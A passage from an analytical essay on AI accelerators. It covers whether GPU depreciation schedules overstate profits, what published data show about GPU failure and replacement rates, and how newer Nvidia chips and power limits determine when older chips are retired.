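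Burry may be wrong about how long chips are useful but right that the companies record too little depreciation in the early years. *The Depreciation Battleground* accepts the second point, although its author bets on the opposite side from Burry. It describes a "value cascade", in which the newest chips train frontier models, the previous design moves to demanding inference, and the one before that takes on bulk work. One of its examples is a nightly job at YouTube that turns every new video into a list of numbers for use in search. Old A100s do this well because a 40-minute delay doesn't matter. But chips earn less at each step down the cascade, while a straight-line schedule charges the same depreciation every year.

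*Mind The GAAP Again* draws a comparison with Bitcoin mining because a mining machine earns most of its Bitcoin early. Its remaining earnings fall much faster than its book value does on a five-year straight-line schedule.

If the $300 billion of chips in the earlier example last six years but their benefits decline in line with the sum-of-years-digits method, companies should charge about $86 billion, $71 billion and $57 billion in the first three years, or $214 billion altogether. On a straight-line schedule they charge $150 billion, a shortfall of $64 billion. If the chips last only three years, the shortfall is $150 billion. So with this pattern of earnings, Burry could be wrong by a factor of two about useful life and still be right about more than 40% of the early shortfall. The real pattern could be flatter or steeper, and a shortage that raises rents on old chips makes it flatter.

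### Faster chips against better software

Past GPU lifespans seem to support the companies' long schedules. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* reports, for example, that Microsoft's cloud service kept several early Nvidia GPUs until seven to nine years after their launch. Burry replies that such cases are no longer very informative, because Nvidia now releases designs more often and each is far more efficient than the last. He cites Nvidia's claim that its Blackwell chips are 25 times as energy-efficient as the H100 at inference.

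Burry also cites a 2025 podcast in which Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he "didn't want to get stuck with massive scale of one generation", since later chips would need different power and cooling. Burry took this as a sign that the six-year schedule was fiction. But Nadella was talking about when to buy and how to build, and a company may want to spread its purchases over several designs even if each design stays useful for six years. His remark does suggest that a building full of old racks may not easily take new ones, which could make owners slower to replace their chips.

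By November 2026, Nadella was arguing the opposite, with the claim about software and old hardware that Rajgopal reports from the DealBook Summit. A year earlier, the research firm Alpine Macro had estimated that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, according to Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*. In August 2026, Nvidia was using this idea to sell chips, telling customers that its programming platform, CUDA, lets engineers keep improving older designs and so makes the chips "rentable, durable and financeable", as quoted in Webull's *Nvidia Wants Customers to Buy New AI Chips*.

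Software that makes an old chip twice as fast halves the electricity cost of each piece of work, which helps the chip cover its operating cost. It helps less against newer chips, because they usually get better software too. If the A100 and its successor both double in speed, the A100 can do twice as much work but is still as far behind as before. For the chips left over in a stall, that extra capacity matters more than the effect on accounts, because engineers could keep improving the software even if nobody bought another chip.

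### An estimate, an error or a fraud

Burry used the word "fraud", but the accountants mostly disagree with him on this. Usvyatsky calls it a myth that companies will have to correct long GPU lives as errors. To treat a past estimate as an error, someone would have to show that it was unreasonable given the information available at the time, or that the company had not followed the rules, and not just that a later estimate was better.

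However, Usvyatsky doesn't think six years is right. She expects companies with six-year lives to follow Amazon and shorten them for GPUs. She faults them for not reviewing their schedules as GPUs took over from ordinary processors. Neglect fits the dates of the extensions better than a plan to exaggerate profits from AI does.

Cooper, writing on The Footnotes Analyst in September 2026, goes further in defense of the companies. He is not persuaded that the useful lives they assume are unreasonable, and he sees no evidence of manipulation in the differences between companies, because each must go by its own replacement plans. He accepts that companies deserve skepticism, since until recently almost every change had raised reported profit, but he thinks critics are wrong to presume that a longer life reflects dubious accounting. He thinks the main faults are in the accounting rules.

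Parker is less comfortable with the same facts. In January 2025, Amazon and Meta changed their useful-life estimates in opposite directions, each after a formal study, and both companies' auditors agreed. Parker thinks this shows how widely the rules let estimates vary. He wants companies to say how they expect to use old chips after new ones replace them, because a long useful life for chips that a company is quickly replacing makes sense only if there is less demanding work for them.

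Cooper and Parker are compatible up to a point. Cooper shows that differences between schedules don't prove manipulation, and Parker shows that a schedule can be inaccurate even if an auditor has approved it. Neither provides evidence about how long the chips will earn money. The public evidence falls well short of supporting the accusation of fraud. It is much more plausible that profits are somewhat overstated in the early years.

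### Rajgopal's three questions and Meta's chips

Rajgopal thinks people in this debate mix up three questions: whether companies spread the cost of chips too slowly, whether they are spending enough just to keep up, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. Burry's $176 billion figure concerns only the first.

Keeping up requires what Warren Buffett called maintenance spending. In his 1986 letter to shareholders, Buffett proposed a measure of profit that takes it into account:

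owner earnings = reported profit + depreciation and similar charges − maintenance spending

Maintenance spending is what a company must spend to keep its competitive position and sales volume. Suppose a company depreciates the $300 billion of chips over six years, at $50 billion a year, and reports a profit of $20 billion. If its maintenance spending is $70 billion a year, its owner earnings are zero. On a three-year schedule, depreciation rises to $100 billion and the profit becomes a loss of $30 billion, but owner earnings are still zero (ignoring taxes). An investor who used this measure would not care which schedule the company chose. However, the $70 billion is hard to estimate because companies do not disclose their maintenance spending.

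Maintenance spending can exceed depreciation in a race, because a company must match its rivals' new chips even while its old ones still work. This spending would probably fall in a stall, because a company can hold its position with the chips it has if no rival is upgrading.

Dubach roughly estimates how much extra revenue Alphabet would need to justify the $90 billion a year that it planned to spend on AI in 2025. Spreading $90 billion over five years gives $18 billion a year in depreciation, and investors' required return of 10% adds $9 billion. At a 70% margin, Alphabet would need about $40 billion of extra revenue a year. With a three-year life, it would need about $56 billion. A shorter life makes the spending harder to justify, but the outcome also depends on how much revenue Alphabet earns, so it could miss the lower target even if its chips lasted a decade.

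Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to see how much an outsider can find out, and he published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have, and because it doesn't rent computing to outsiders, which makes its figures easier to interpret. He concludes that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. In a shorter version for Forbes, he asked for a "fleet table" that investors can audit.

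A reconstruction like this can help estimate the ages of the chips, but not what they earn. Meta uses many of its chips to decide which advertisements people see, and the resulting revenue also depends on its software, data and engineers. Rajgopal calls a chip's value inside its owner's business its "value in use", and regards it as the right basis for deciding whether to keep the chip running, but outsiders can't observe it. Meta added at least $29.6 billion of servers and network assets in 2025. Spread over 5.5 years, that is a charge of $5.4 billion a year, and over three years it would be $9.9 billion. Outsiders can't tell from published accounts which of these is closer to the truth.

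### What the argument implies for the chips themselves

Nvidia's release schedule is documented, and Burry's arithmetic works for a given useful life. The disagreement is over his claim that useful life can't be much longer than the product cycle. Accounting rules don't settle this, because they require a company to use its own expectations, which are only as reliable as the facts behind them. If a large share of chips fail in their fourth year, or if new designs make running them a waste of electricity, six years is too long whatever a company plans. Resale prices and rents also matter, because a high resale value can offset a short life.

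A wrong depreciation schedule doesn't change what a chip can do. In Burry's example, an airline may carry its old airliners on the books at almost nothing, but they can all still fly at Thanksgiving. A compute overhang consists of the same kind of spare capacity.

Overstated profits can indirectly increase the installed stock of chips, because managers and investors who believe them will probably pay for more chips than they would otherwise. Burry compares Nvidia with Cisco, which supplied network equipment during the internet boom of the late 1990s, when telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. Less than 5% of American fiber capacity was in operation in the early 2000s, according to Dubach. The cable remained in place after Cisco's shareholders lost most of their money.

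Chips age faster than cable, so the comparison may not hold for long. But if Burry is right that long schedules overstate profits, a collapse in funding is more likely, and more chips would be in place when it began than if companies had used shorter schedules. Owners might then write the chips down, or go bankrupt and leave them to their creditors. The new owners would have good reason to keep running the chips as long as the revenue covered the operating cost.

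## How often accelerators fail under heavy load

Running a bankrupt company's chips is profitable only if they still work. The few published counts of replaced chips suggest losses of around 1% a year, although they provide little evidence about chips more than three years old. The widely repeated claim that AI work wears out a GPU in one to three years implies much higher losses. If it is right, most of the chips left over at the start of a stall would be dead before anyone wanted them for a large training run.

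### Interruptions, errors and replacements

People often confuse three different events when they discuss accelerator failures. A job interruption occurs when a program stops, often one running on thousands of chips. A recoverable error is a chip fault that a reset, a reboot or the chip's own circuits can clear. A replacement occurs when technicians remove a chip they can't get working. Only replacements are direct evidence of how long chips physically last, and even they slightly overstate losses, because manufacturers can repair some of the returned chips.

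Interruptions are common because large training runs are usually synchronous, so every GPU has to be working at the same time. One fault, such as a software bug or a bad cable, can stop the whole run, and engineers then restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, studied Meta's A100s and found that jobs on eight GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days before a failure, while jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours. The larger jobs failed sooner because they had 128 times as many GPUs, each about as reliable as those in the small jobs.

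A chip can have a serious memory error and stay in service. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes how the A100 and H100 handle memory errors. The memory automatically corrects a single flipped bit, but it can't correct two that flip together, which usually crash the job. At the next reset, the GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare, which it can do up to 512 times. Operators replace a GPU if it runs out of spare rows or keeps producing errors.

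### What makes chips fail

Newer chips have more memory, so memory errors can be more frequent. On Delta, the University of Illinois system that Cui and colleagues studied, an A100 averaged 32 years between uncorrectable memory errors and an H100 about ten. Most of the difference comes from the H100 having 2.4 times as much memory. Per gigabyte, its time between errors was only 24% shorter. Cui and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from lower voltages and from having more memory stacks, which makes heat harder to remove.

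The best evidence on heat comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019. Its GPUs sat in vertical stacks, and cold air entered at the bottom. Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that in the lowest and coolest section, more than 95% of GPUs were still working after three years. After six years, more than 90% were still working at the bottom of that section, but only a little over 60% at the top.

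Temperature changes can also damage chips. The graphics analyst Jon Peddie, quoted in GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*, says that switching a chip on and off is what harms it, because repeated heating and cooling strains its connections. If so, steady heavy use may be easier on a chip than stopping and starting. But training isn't perfectly steady. In Meta's Llama 3 run, so many GPUs paused or resumed together that the data center's power use could change by tens of megawatts.

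Many faults appear early. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training language models on a brand-new cluster and cites the cluster's newness as a reason to expect more faulty GPUs. On Delta, critical errors occurred about every nine minutes during testing, before the system opened to users, and every 1.4 hours afterwards. Engineers call this pattern a bathtub curve, in which the failure rate starts high, falls to a low level for years and rises again as parts wear out. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), demanding training work can also activate faults in marginal chips that would pass the factory's stress tests.

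Some defective GPUs keep running but give wrong results, which engineers call silent data corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues), a study of ByteDance's training runs, found that the usual tests miss some of these chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to just seven servers in a recent Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs.

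Operators keep spare servers to cover these failures. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 60 servers with eight GPUs each, with four more servers in reserve. Hardware problems came up almost every week, and each time the team swapped in a reserve server and restarted from the latest checkpoint. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs on machines like Delta's would need about 5% spare capacity to be available 99.9% of the time. Most of that covers servers that are temporarily out of action. In one case on Delta, a server with a faulty GPU was unavailable for 23 hours until a reboot fixed it.

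### The 9% figure

The most quoted numbers on GPU failure come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model it trained on up to 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, the run had 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned. Of the 419 unplanned ones, Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. (The report gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but it is 35%.) Scaling these two causes up to a year gives:

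(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09

That is nine interruptions a year for every hundred GPUs. Meta counted halts in a job, so the figure doesn't mean that nine of every hundred GPUs died each year, although Zeoli complains that people often repeat it as a 9% failure rate. A GPU that crashed the run four times before anyone identified it would count four times, and one that recovered after a reset would still count once. The count could also miss some replaced GPUs, such as those that failed a health check while outside the run.

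Meta adds that staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the other problems. More than three GPUs may have died, because automation can take a bad server out of the run and a technician may find a dead GPU in it later.

The same calculation gives very different rates for other clusters. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports one or two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs used to train the language model BLOOM, or 14% to 27% a year. Kokolis and colleagues recorded 6.5 failures per thousand server-days on one Meta cluster and 2.34 on another. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 30 and 11 failures a year per hundred GPUs, although many had nothing to do with GPUs. On the first cluster, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per thousand server-days within a year, for reasons that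 reveal little about how fast chips wear out: a driver bug, some bad network links, and new health checks that found previously undetected faults.

Meta's interruption rate has also fallen. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8 unplanned interruptions per thousand server-days, assuming eight GPUs per server, and the run on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3. Salpekar and colleagues say that faulty GPU computation used to be the top cause but now accounts for only 7.4% of interruptions, partly because Meta isolates faulty GPUs faster. GPU memory is now the top cause, at 22.9%.

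### Six replacements on Delta

Cui and colleagues counted replacements among 448 A100s from October 2022 to March 2025 and among 608 H100s for the last 146 days of that period. The operators replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults they could not repair.

| | A100 | H100 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-years of use | 1,099 | 243 | 1,342 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 | 16,642 |
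| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Replaced per year | 0.36% | 0.82% | 0.45% |
| 95% interval for the yearly rate | 0.1% to 0.9% | 0.1% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 1.0% |
| Replacements expected at 9% a year | 99 | 22 | 121 |

The intervals assume that GPUs fail independently and at a constant rate. They are wide because there were few replacements, too few to tell whether H100s need replacing more often than A100s. But 9% is far outside the interval for either chip on this system. There was only about one replacement for every 2,800 critical errors, so error counts are an even worse guide to replacements than interruption counts.

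Delta was easier on its GPUs than a commercial training cluster. Its A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and its H100s 41%, and liquid cooling kept them at around 40°C. If failures rise in proportion to use, the failure rates at full load would be about 0.7% a year for the A100s and 2% for the H100s. The operators had also removed bad parts before the study period began. The H100s were nearly new, and they were a version that Nvidia packages with its own CPU. That version may fail more or less often than the standard one. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) compares 10,693 GPUs of the A100's generation across Delta and two other supercomputers, because one site's hardware and workload can bias the results.

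### Older and busier fleets

Summit, the successor to Titan at Oak Ridge, had 27,756 V100s. Zeoli reports that they ran at over 80% utilization for five and a half years and that only 0.4% of them, or about 110, ever had a double-bit memory error. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, the laboratory's own study of these errors, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues write that the errors are rare but always end the job. This is strong evidence that V100 memory held up well under load. The 0.4% figure isn't a replacement rate, though, because a GPU can fail in other ways, and one that has had a double-bit error may go on working.

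Kokolis and colleagues studied two clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s, which were more than 80% busy over 11 months. Technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often on the cluster that trained large language models as on the one used mainly for computer vision. Kokolis and colleagues think the heavier workload may be the reason. If so, how hard a GPU works affects how often it needs replacing. For illustration, three times Delta's A100 rate would be 1.1% a year.

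*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that operators of the French supercomputer Jean Zay use GPUs for intensive computing for five to six years, at 85% to 94% of capacity, and then move them to lighter work for several more. The paper therefore spreads the emissions from manufacturing a GPU over ten years. Keeping GPUs this long would make little sense if most died within three years, but it doesn't show how many fail along the way. Goedecke cites a February 2026 remark by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server. That doesn't show how many GPUs failed either, because Amazon may have replaced GPUs inside those servers.

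Titan is the main evidence on the other side. In the upper part of its coolest section, survival fell from roughly 95% after three years to a little over 60% after six, a loss of about 15% a year. This may reflect a weakness in one design, or poor cooling. But anyone who had measured Titan's GPUs for only two and a half years, the length of Cui and colleagues' study of Delta's A100s, would have badly underestimated how many would fail later.

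### Where "one to three years" came from

In October 2024, the pseudonymous investor Tech Fund posted part of an interview in which an unnamed AI architect at Google said of GPUs at constant high utilization, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported the comments, adding that cloud companies keep GPUs 60% to 70% busy on AI work and that a GPU used this much would typically last one or two years. Other outlets repeated the story, including TrendForce in *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024). GIXtools reports that Google responded that the comments were inaccurate.

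Goedecke, who traced the quotation, thinks it came from a service that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions. If so, the architect had an incentive to sound confident. The words "I think" also suggest a guess, since someone who knew how often Google's GPUs fail could have given the rate. Google has its own incentive to deny the claim, because it rents out GPUs and depreciates its servers over six years.

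The data don't support the claim. If half of all GPUs failed within three years, the failure rate would be about 23% a year, and Delta's operators would have had to replace around 250 A100s instead of four. Delta's lighter load can't plausibly explain so large a gap, and Jean Zay and Summit ran their GPUs harder than the 60% to 70% in the story. Three years might be a fair guess at how long a frontier company wants to keep a GPU, which depends on what newer chips offer. The architect may have meant that, although the news stories were plainly about chips wearing out.

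### Blackwell

All of these studies cover older designs. Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, draws more power per chip, and Nvidia sells much of it in liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs that work as one unit. No operator appears to have published replacement rates for a Blackwell fleet. Even the February 2026 paper by Salpekar and colleagues breaks down failures for GPUs with the H100's type of memory.

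Early reports on the reliability of GB200 NVL72 racks were unfavorable. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists unreliability and backplane downtime among its main topics. The backplane is the wiring that connects the GPUs in a rack, so a fault there can stop many healthy GPUs at once.

*GPU Useful Life*, an online compilation of research notes, cites Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that 15% of deployed Blackwell GPUs have to go back to the manufacturer. Its sources are a podcast from March 2026 and an online discussion, and it describes the returns as early failures that operators can screen out. The 15% figure can't be converted into a yearly failure rate without knowing how many of the returned GPUs had actually failed, and over what period.

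If the figure is right, high early returns would still do little to shrink the stock during a long stall, unless the stall began before Nvidia had replaced the faulty GPUs in the last batch. While companies are buying heavily, a large share of their GPUs are new and failures are frequent, but the manufacturer replaces the faulty ones. Once buying stops, the GPUs soon age past the period of early failures, and the failure rate should drop until wear sets in. How reliable Blackwell GPUs are in their fifth year matters far more, and the first large deployments won't reach that age until about 2029.

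### How many chips would survive

If a working GPU is equally likely to fail at any age, the share still alive after t years is:

share alive = exp(−λt)

λ is the yearly failure rate, so 1% a year means λ = 0.01. The table covers rates from about the one found on Delta up to the misread Llama 3 figure. The 3% row uses the top of the interval for Delta's H100s.

| Yearly failure rate | Alive after three years | After five years | After ten years |
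|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 3% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| 9% | 76% | 64% | 41% |

Even at a failure rate of 9% a year, nearly two thirds of the GPUs would still work after five years. So physical failure can't support the argument that the overhang would erode over that period, unless chips fail much faster than any of the replacement data suggest. Over ten years, the failure rate matters a great deal.

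The formula's weakness is that it assumes a constant failure rate. If λ changes with age, the exponent becomes the sum of the yearly rates. Suppose a GPU design loses 1% a year for four years and then 15% a year, as in the worse-placed part of Titan. After seven years the exponent is 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49, and 61% of the GPUs still work, compared with 93% at a constant 1%. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in the error rate on Delta after the testing period, which is reassuring about the first two and a half years but not about later years.

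Aging would disrupt huge training runs well before it wore out the stock of accelerators. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. With ordinary synchronous training, each failure delays the run by ten minutes, so only 44% of the time is productive. Their method restarts only the affected group of GPUs, which cuts the delay to three minutes and raises the productive share to 80%. If old GPUs failed twice as often, the productive share would drop to about two thirds even with this method. Inference would suffer much less, because a fault stops only the few GPUs running one copy of a model.

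Owners would also have to keep making repairs. If 1% of GPUs fail each year, 95% still work after five years, but without repairs only 67% of eight-GPU servers still have all eight working. Technicians could restore most of the other servers by moving working GPUs between broken servers, as long as someone was still paying them.

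## How new chips make old ones obsolete

Operators usually retire accelerators while they still work, because newer ones do the same job for less money or less electricity. How soon they do it depends on how much better the new chips are and whether they have enough power to run old and new chips at once.

### Nvidia's release calendar

Nvidia gets most of the money companies spend on accelerators. In 2024 it said it would release a new AI chip every year instead of about every two years. The table shows when Nvidia presented each design at its developer conference and when the design began to sell in volume. The sales figures for 2023 to 2025 are estimates by Epoch AI, in 2025 dollars.

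| Design | Presented | First volume sales |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | May 2020 | 2020 |
| H100 (Hopper) | March 2022 | Released October 2022; $1.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | March 2024 | $7.7 billion in the last quarter of 2024 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | March 2025 | $9.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025 |
| Vera Rubin | March 2025 | $20 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026 |
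| Rubin Ultra | March 2025 | Planned for 2027 |
| Feynman | March 2025 | Planned for 2028 |

Nvidia confirmed on November 17, 2026 that Vera Rubin racks had shipped. The $20 billion figure comes from *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The planned dates come from *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026), which also reports that hyperscalers got Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell racks took.

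The yearly pace includes improved versions of an existing generation, such as Blackwell Ultra. New generations still begin selling about two years apart, so they have sped up less than "a new chip every year" suggests. The gap was 29 months between the A100 and the H100, about two years between the H100 and Blackwell, and slightly less between Blackwell and Rubin.

Sales of one generation of chips drop sharply soon after the next goes on sale. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the H100 and the closely related H200 peaked at $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024, just before Blackwell arrived, and had fallen to $0.6 billion by the last quarter of 2025.

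Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said in March 2025 that "when Blackwell starts shipping in volume, you couldn't give Hoppers away" (*Depreciation*, a 2025 blog post, quotes the remark from The Economist). Huang had a commercial interest in promoting Blackwell. He was roughly right about new Hoppers, although Nvidia also had its own reasons to switch production to the newer design. But he was wrong about the Hoppers that companies already owned. Renting an H100, which is a Hopper chip, cost more in May 2026 than at the start of that year. Buyers have to pay for whichever chip they choose, so they pick the better one, but companies that own Hoppers have already paid for them.

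### Gains per dollar and per watt

According to Epoch AI, the GB200 offers 1.76 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H100 at its 2025 price, counting only the price of the accelerator. The ratio is 2.33 for the GB300 and was about 0.65 for the A100. Across all the designs Epoch AI tracks, including Google's and Amazon's, performance per dollar rose by an average of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

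Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Two identical chips can therefore have quite different economic lives depending only on when they were bought. A company that bought H100s in early 2023 had almost two years before Nvidia sold anything much better, while one that bought them in late 2024 had far less time.

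The measured gains from newer chips vary greatly with the job. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports inference tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis ran on close to 1,000 GPUs. Many of the tests used DeepSeek R1, a large open model. Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as Hopper per dollar of total ownership cost when each user received 40 tokens a second, and 65 times as many at 116 tokens a second.

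Part of Blackwell's advantage comes from memory and wiring. DeepSeek R1's roughly 670 billion weights take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model has to be split across servers. The network between servers is roughly seven to ten times slower than the links inside a 72-GPU Blackwell rack. The faster links help most when users get answers at moderate speeds. At very high speeds, the GPUs handle so few requests at once that the slower network can keep up, so the links probably don't explain why the gap grows to 65-fold. Blackwell can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't.

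The 65-fold gain is for an unusually demanding service. Patel and colleagues found that a typical company selling access to DeepSeek R1 delivered about 35 tokens a second to each user, so the 9.7-fold gain is closer to ordinary use. Even this smaller gain is for a model that suits Blackwell racks very well.

The gains in energy efficiency look much smaller in a broader set of tests. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 46 models on H100s and on B200s, which are Blackwell GPUs in ordinary servers, and compared the two at equal limits on response time. The B200 used less energy per token in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons. The median saving was 35%, which means about 1.5 times as much text from the same electricity, but results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The median saving was 15% for image generation and only 4% for video.

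Nvidia's claim of a 25-fold gain in energy efficiency, which Burry used against the six-year schedules, is far higher than this. Some of the gap is probably because Chung and colleagues didn't test 72-GPU racks. Estimates from specifications can also be too high. *The 1/W Law* (2026) projected that a B200 would produce 2.8 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an H100 on one model with 70 billion weights. That is well above the measured median for all models, though within the measured range.

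More and faster memory can reduce energy use even without a new chip generation. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found that the H200 used 16% to 39% less energy per token than the H100 on three small models. Both are Hopper chips, but the H200 has more and faster memory.

A newer chip can also be slower at first. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) found that eight B200s ran a 70-billion-weight model 24% to 27% faster than eight of the newer B300s. Software for the B300 was still immature, and the B300 did better in some other tests. Patel and colleagues found that better software doubled the B200's output at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. In one setup, the H200's output didn't change in four months because it was already close to its limit. This weakens the argument that software will keep old chips competitive.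 Better software can still raise their output, but a mature chip may have little left to gain.

Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. If so, counting chips in H100-equivalents, which are based on peak arithmetic, overstates old chips' share of the capacity for running agents.

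### How long a design stays at the frontier

Developers usually stop using an old chip design to train the largest models before they stop using it for other work. Epoch AI measures a design's frontier life up to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It considers that life over once seven months pass without another such model, because 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same modern design were shorter than that.

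Epoch AI's median of 3.9 years is for the five finished designs from the V100 onward. For the seven older ones, the median is 2.6 years and the range is 0.6 to 3.7. Designs seem to last longer at the frontier than they used to, but the two groups aren't very comparable. Before the V100, developers trained their largest models on many kinds of chip, and each design trained an average of only 2.1 frontier models, compared with 9.3 for the later designs.

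Five designs is a small sample, and the method has biases in both directions. It leaves out designs still in frontier use, apparently two of the 14 in the data, and those may turn out to be the longest-lived. But developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the lives look slightly too long. Epoch AI also couldn't identify the hardware for 24 of 88 frontier models, though it determined that only nine of these could affect the result.

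A design's frontier life is also longer than that of most individual chips. The H100 came out in October 2022. If it had the median frontier life, it would have left the frontier around September 2026. But buyers spent the most on H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, and an H100 bought in that quarter would have had only about two years of frontier use. This is close to what Burry says about product cycles, and it would roughly be the chips' whole useful life if they could only be used for frontier training.

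The measure would stop making sense in a long stall. If no developer published a model large enough to count, every chip design, even the best, would leave the frontier after seven months by Epoch AI's test. The 3.9-year figure measures how quickly developers replace training hardware while training runs are growing. It is a poor guide to how long a chip can still train a large model.

### When to switch off an old chip

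An owner with spare power and space should keep a chip running while:

income > operating cost

The purchase price doesn't affect whether an owner should keep running an old chip, because switching it off won't recover the money. Newer chips affect that decision only if they lower the income the old one can earn.

If power is scarce, a kilowatt used by the old chip isn't available to a new one. The owner should then keep the old chip running only while:

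(old income − old operating cost) ÷ old kilowatts > (new income − new operating cost − new purchase cost) ÷ new kilowatts

All the amounts are per hour. The new chip's purchase cost counts because the owner can still avoid it.

Suppose an old chip draws half a kilowatt, earns $1.20 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run, which is close to Zeoli's figures for an A100. A new chip draws one kilowatt, costs $0.80 an hour to run and sells for $50,000. Patel and colleagues give a similar price, about $3.3 million for a 72-GPU Blackwell rack, or $46,000 per GPU. Spread over five years with a 10% annual return for investors, $50,000 comes to about $1.50 an hour.

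Customers pay the same price per unit of work in all three columns, so the new chip's earnings depend on how much work it does. Goedecke cites a rough figure of five times the A100's work for twice the power. The last column assumes three times the work for twice the power, or 1.5 times as much work per kilowatt, which is about the median gain Chung and colleagues measured between the H100 and the B200.

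| Per hour | Old chip | New chip, five times the work | New chip, three times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $1.20 | $6.00 | $3.60 |
| Operating cost | $0.40 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Purchase cost | Already paid | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Left over per chip | $0.80 | $3.70 | $1.30 |
| Left over per kilowatt | $1.60 | $3.70 | $1.30 |

An owner with spare power keeps the old chip in every case, because it brings in $0.80 an hour more than it costs to run. The owner may well buy new chips too.

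When power is scarce, whether an operator should replace old chips depends on how much more work the new chip does. If it does five times the work, each kilowatt is worth $3.70 an hour in new chips and $1.60 in old ones, so replacing the old chips pays off. If it does only three times the work, a kilowatt in new chips is worth $1.30 an hour, so the operator does better to keep the old ones.

If the owner already has the new chips, however, their $1.50 purchase cost has been spent, and the chip that does three times the work leaves the owner $2.80 per kilowatt. It then makes sense to replace the old chips. A company that has ordered more chips than it can power may therefore retire old ones that it would have been better off keeping if it had bought fewer new ones.

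The price of computing has a less obvious effect. Let p be what customers pay for an hour of the old chip's work. With scarce power, the new chip that does five times the work is the better choice if:

5p − $2.30 > 2p − $0.80

Replacing the old chip is worthwhile whenever p is above $0.50, and the old chip covers its operating cost whenever p is above $0.40. So if p falls from $1.20 to $0.45, the owner no longer has a reason to replace the old chip, even though it now earns much less. Low prices weaken the case for buying a new chip more than the case for running one that is already installed. If p fell below $0.40, the owner would switch off the old chip, but any new chips already in place would keep running.

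If a stall lowered the price of computing slightly, old chips could stay in use longer because owners would stop replacing them, but if prices fell severely, the least efficient chips would sit idle.

The scarce-power rule also assumes that the owner can replace an old chip with a new one. If Nvidia has sold out, removing the old chip just leaves an empty slot. *Depreciation* notes that new AI systems need so much more power distribution and cooling that companies haven't been able to install them in older data centers. Old chips in those buildings compete only with other hardware that fits there.

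The operating cost isn't fixed either. In Zeoli's estimate for the A100, electricity is about $0.05 an hour and colocation (renting space, power and cooling in someone else's data center) is another $0.36. A company with its own half-empty building wouldn't save much of that $0.36 by switching a chip off. In a stall, with plenty of space and no new chips to fill it, the income needed to keep an A100 running could be much closer to the cost of electricity and repairs. Burry's point about the A100's electricity use would also matter less, because electricity is such a small part of the total and his point matters most when the grid connection is full.

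### From frontier training to lighter work

Once a chip is no longer used for frontier training, it usually moves down the value cascade, first to demanding inference and then to lighter work, before it is retired. The order isn't strict, since some chips run inference from the day they arrive. The cascade explains how a design can be obsolete for one customer and still useful to another.

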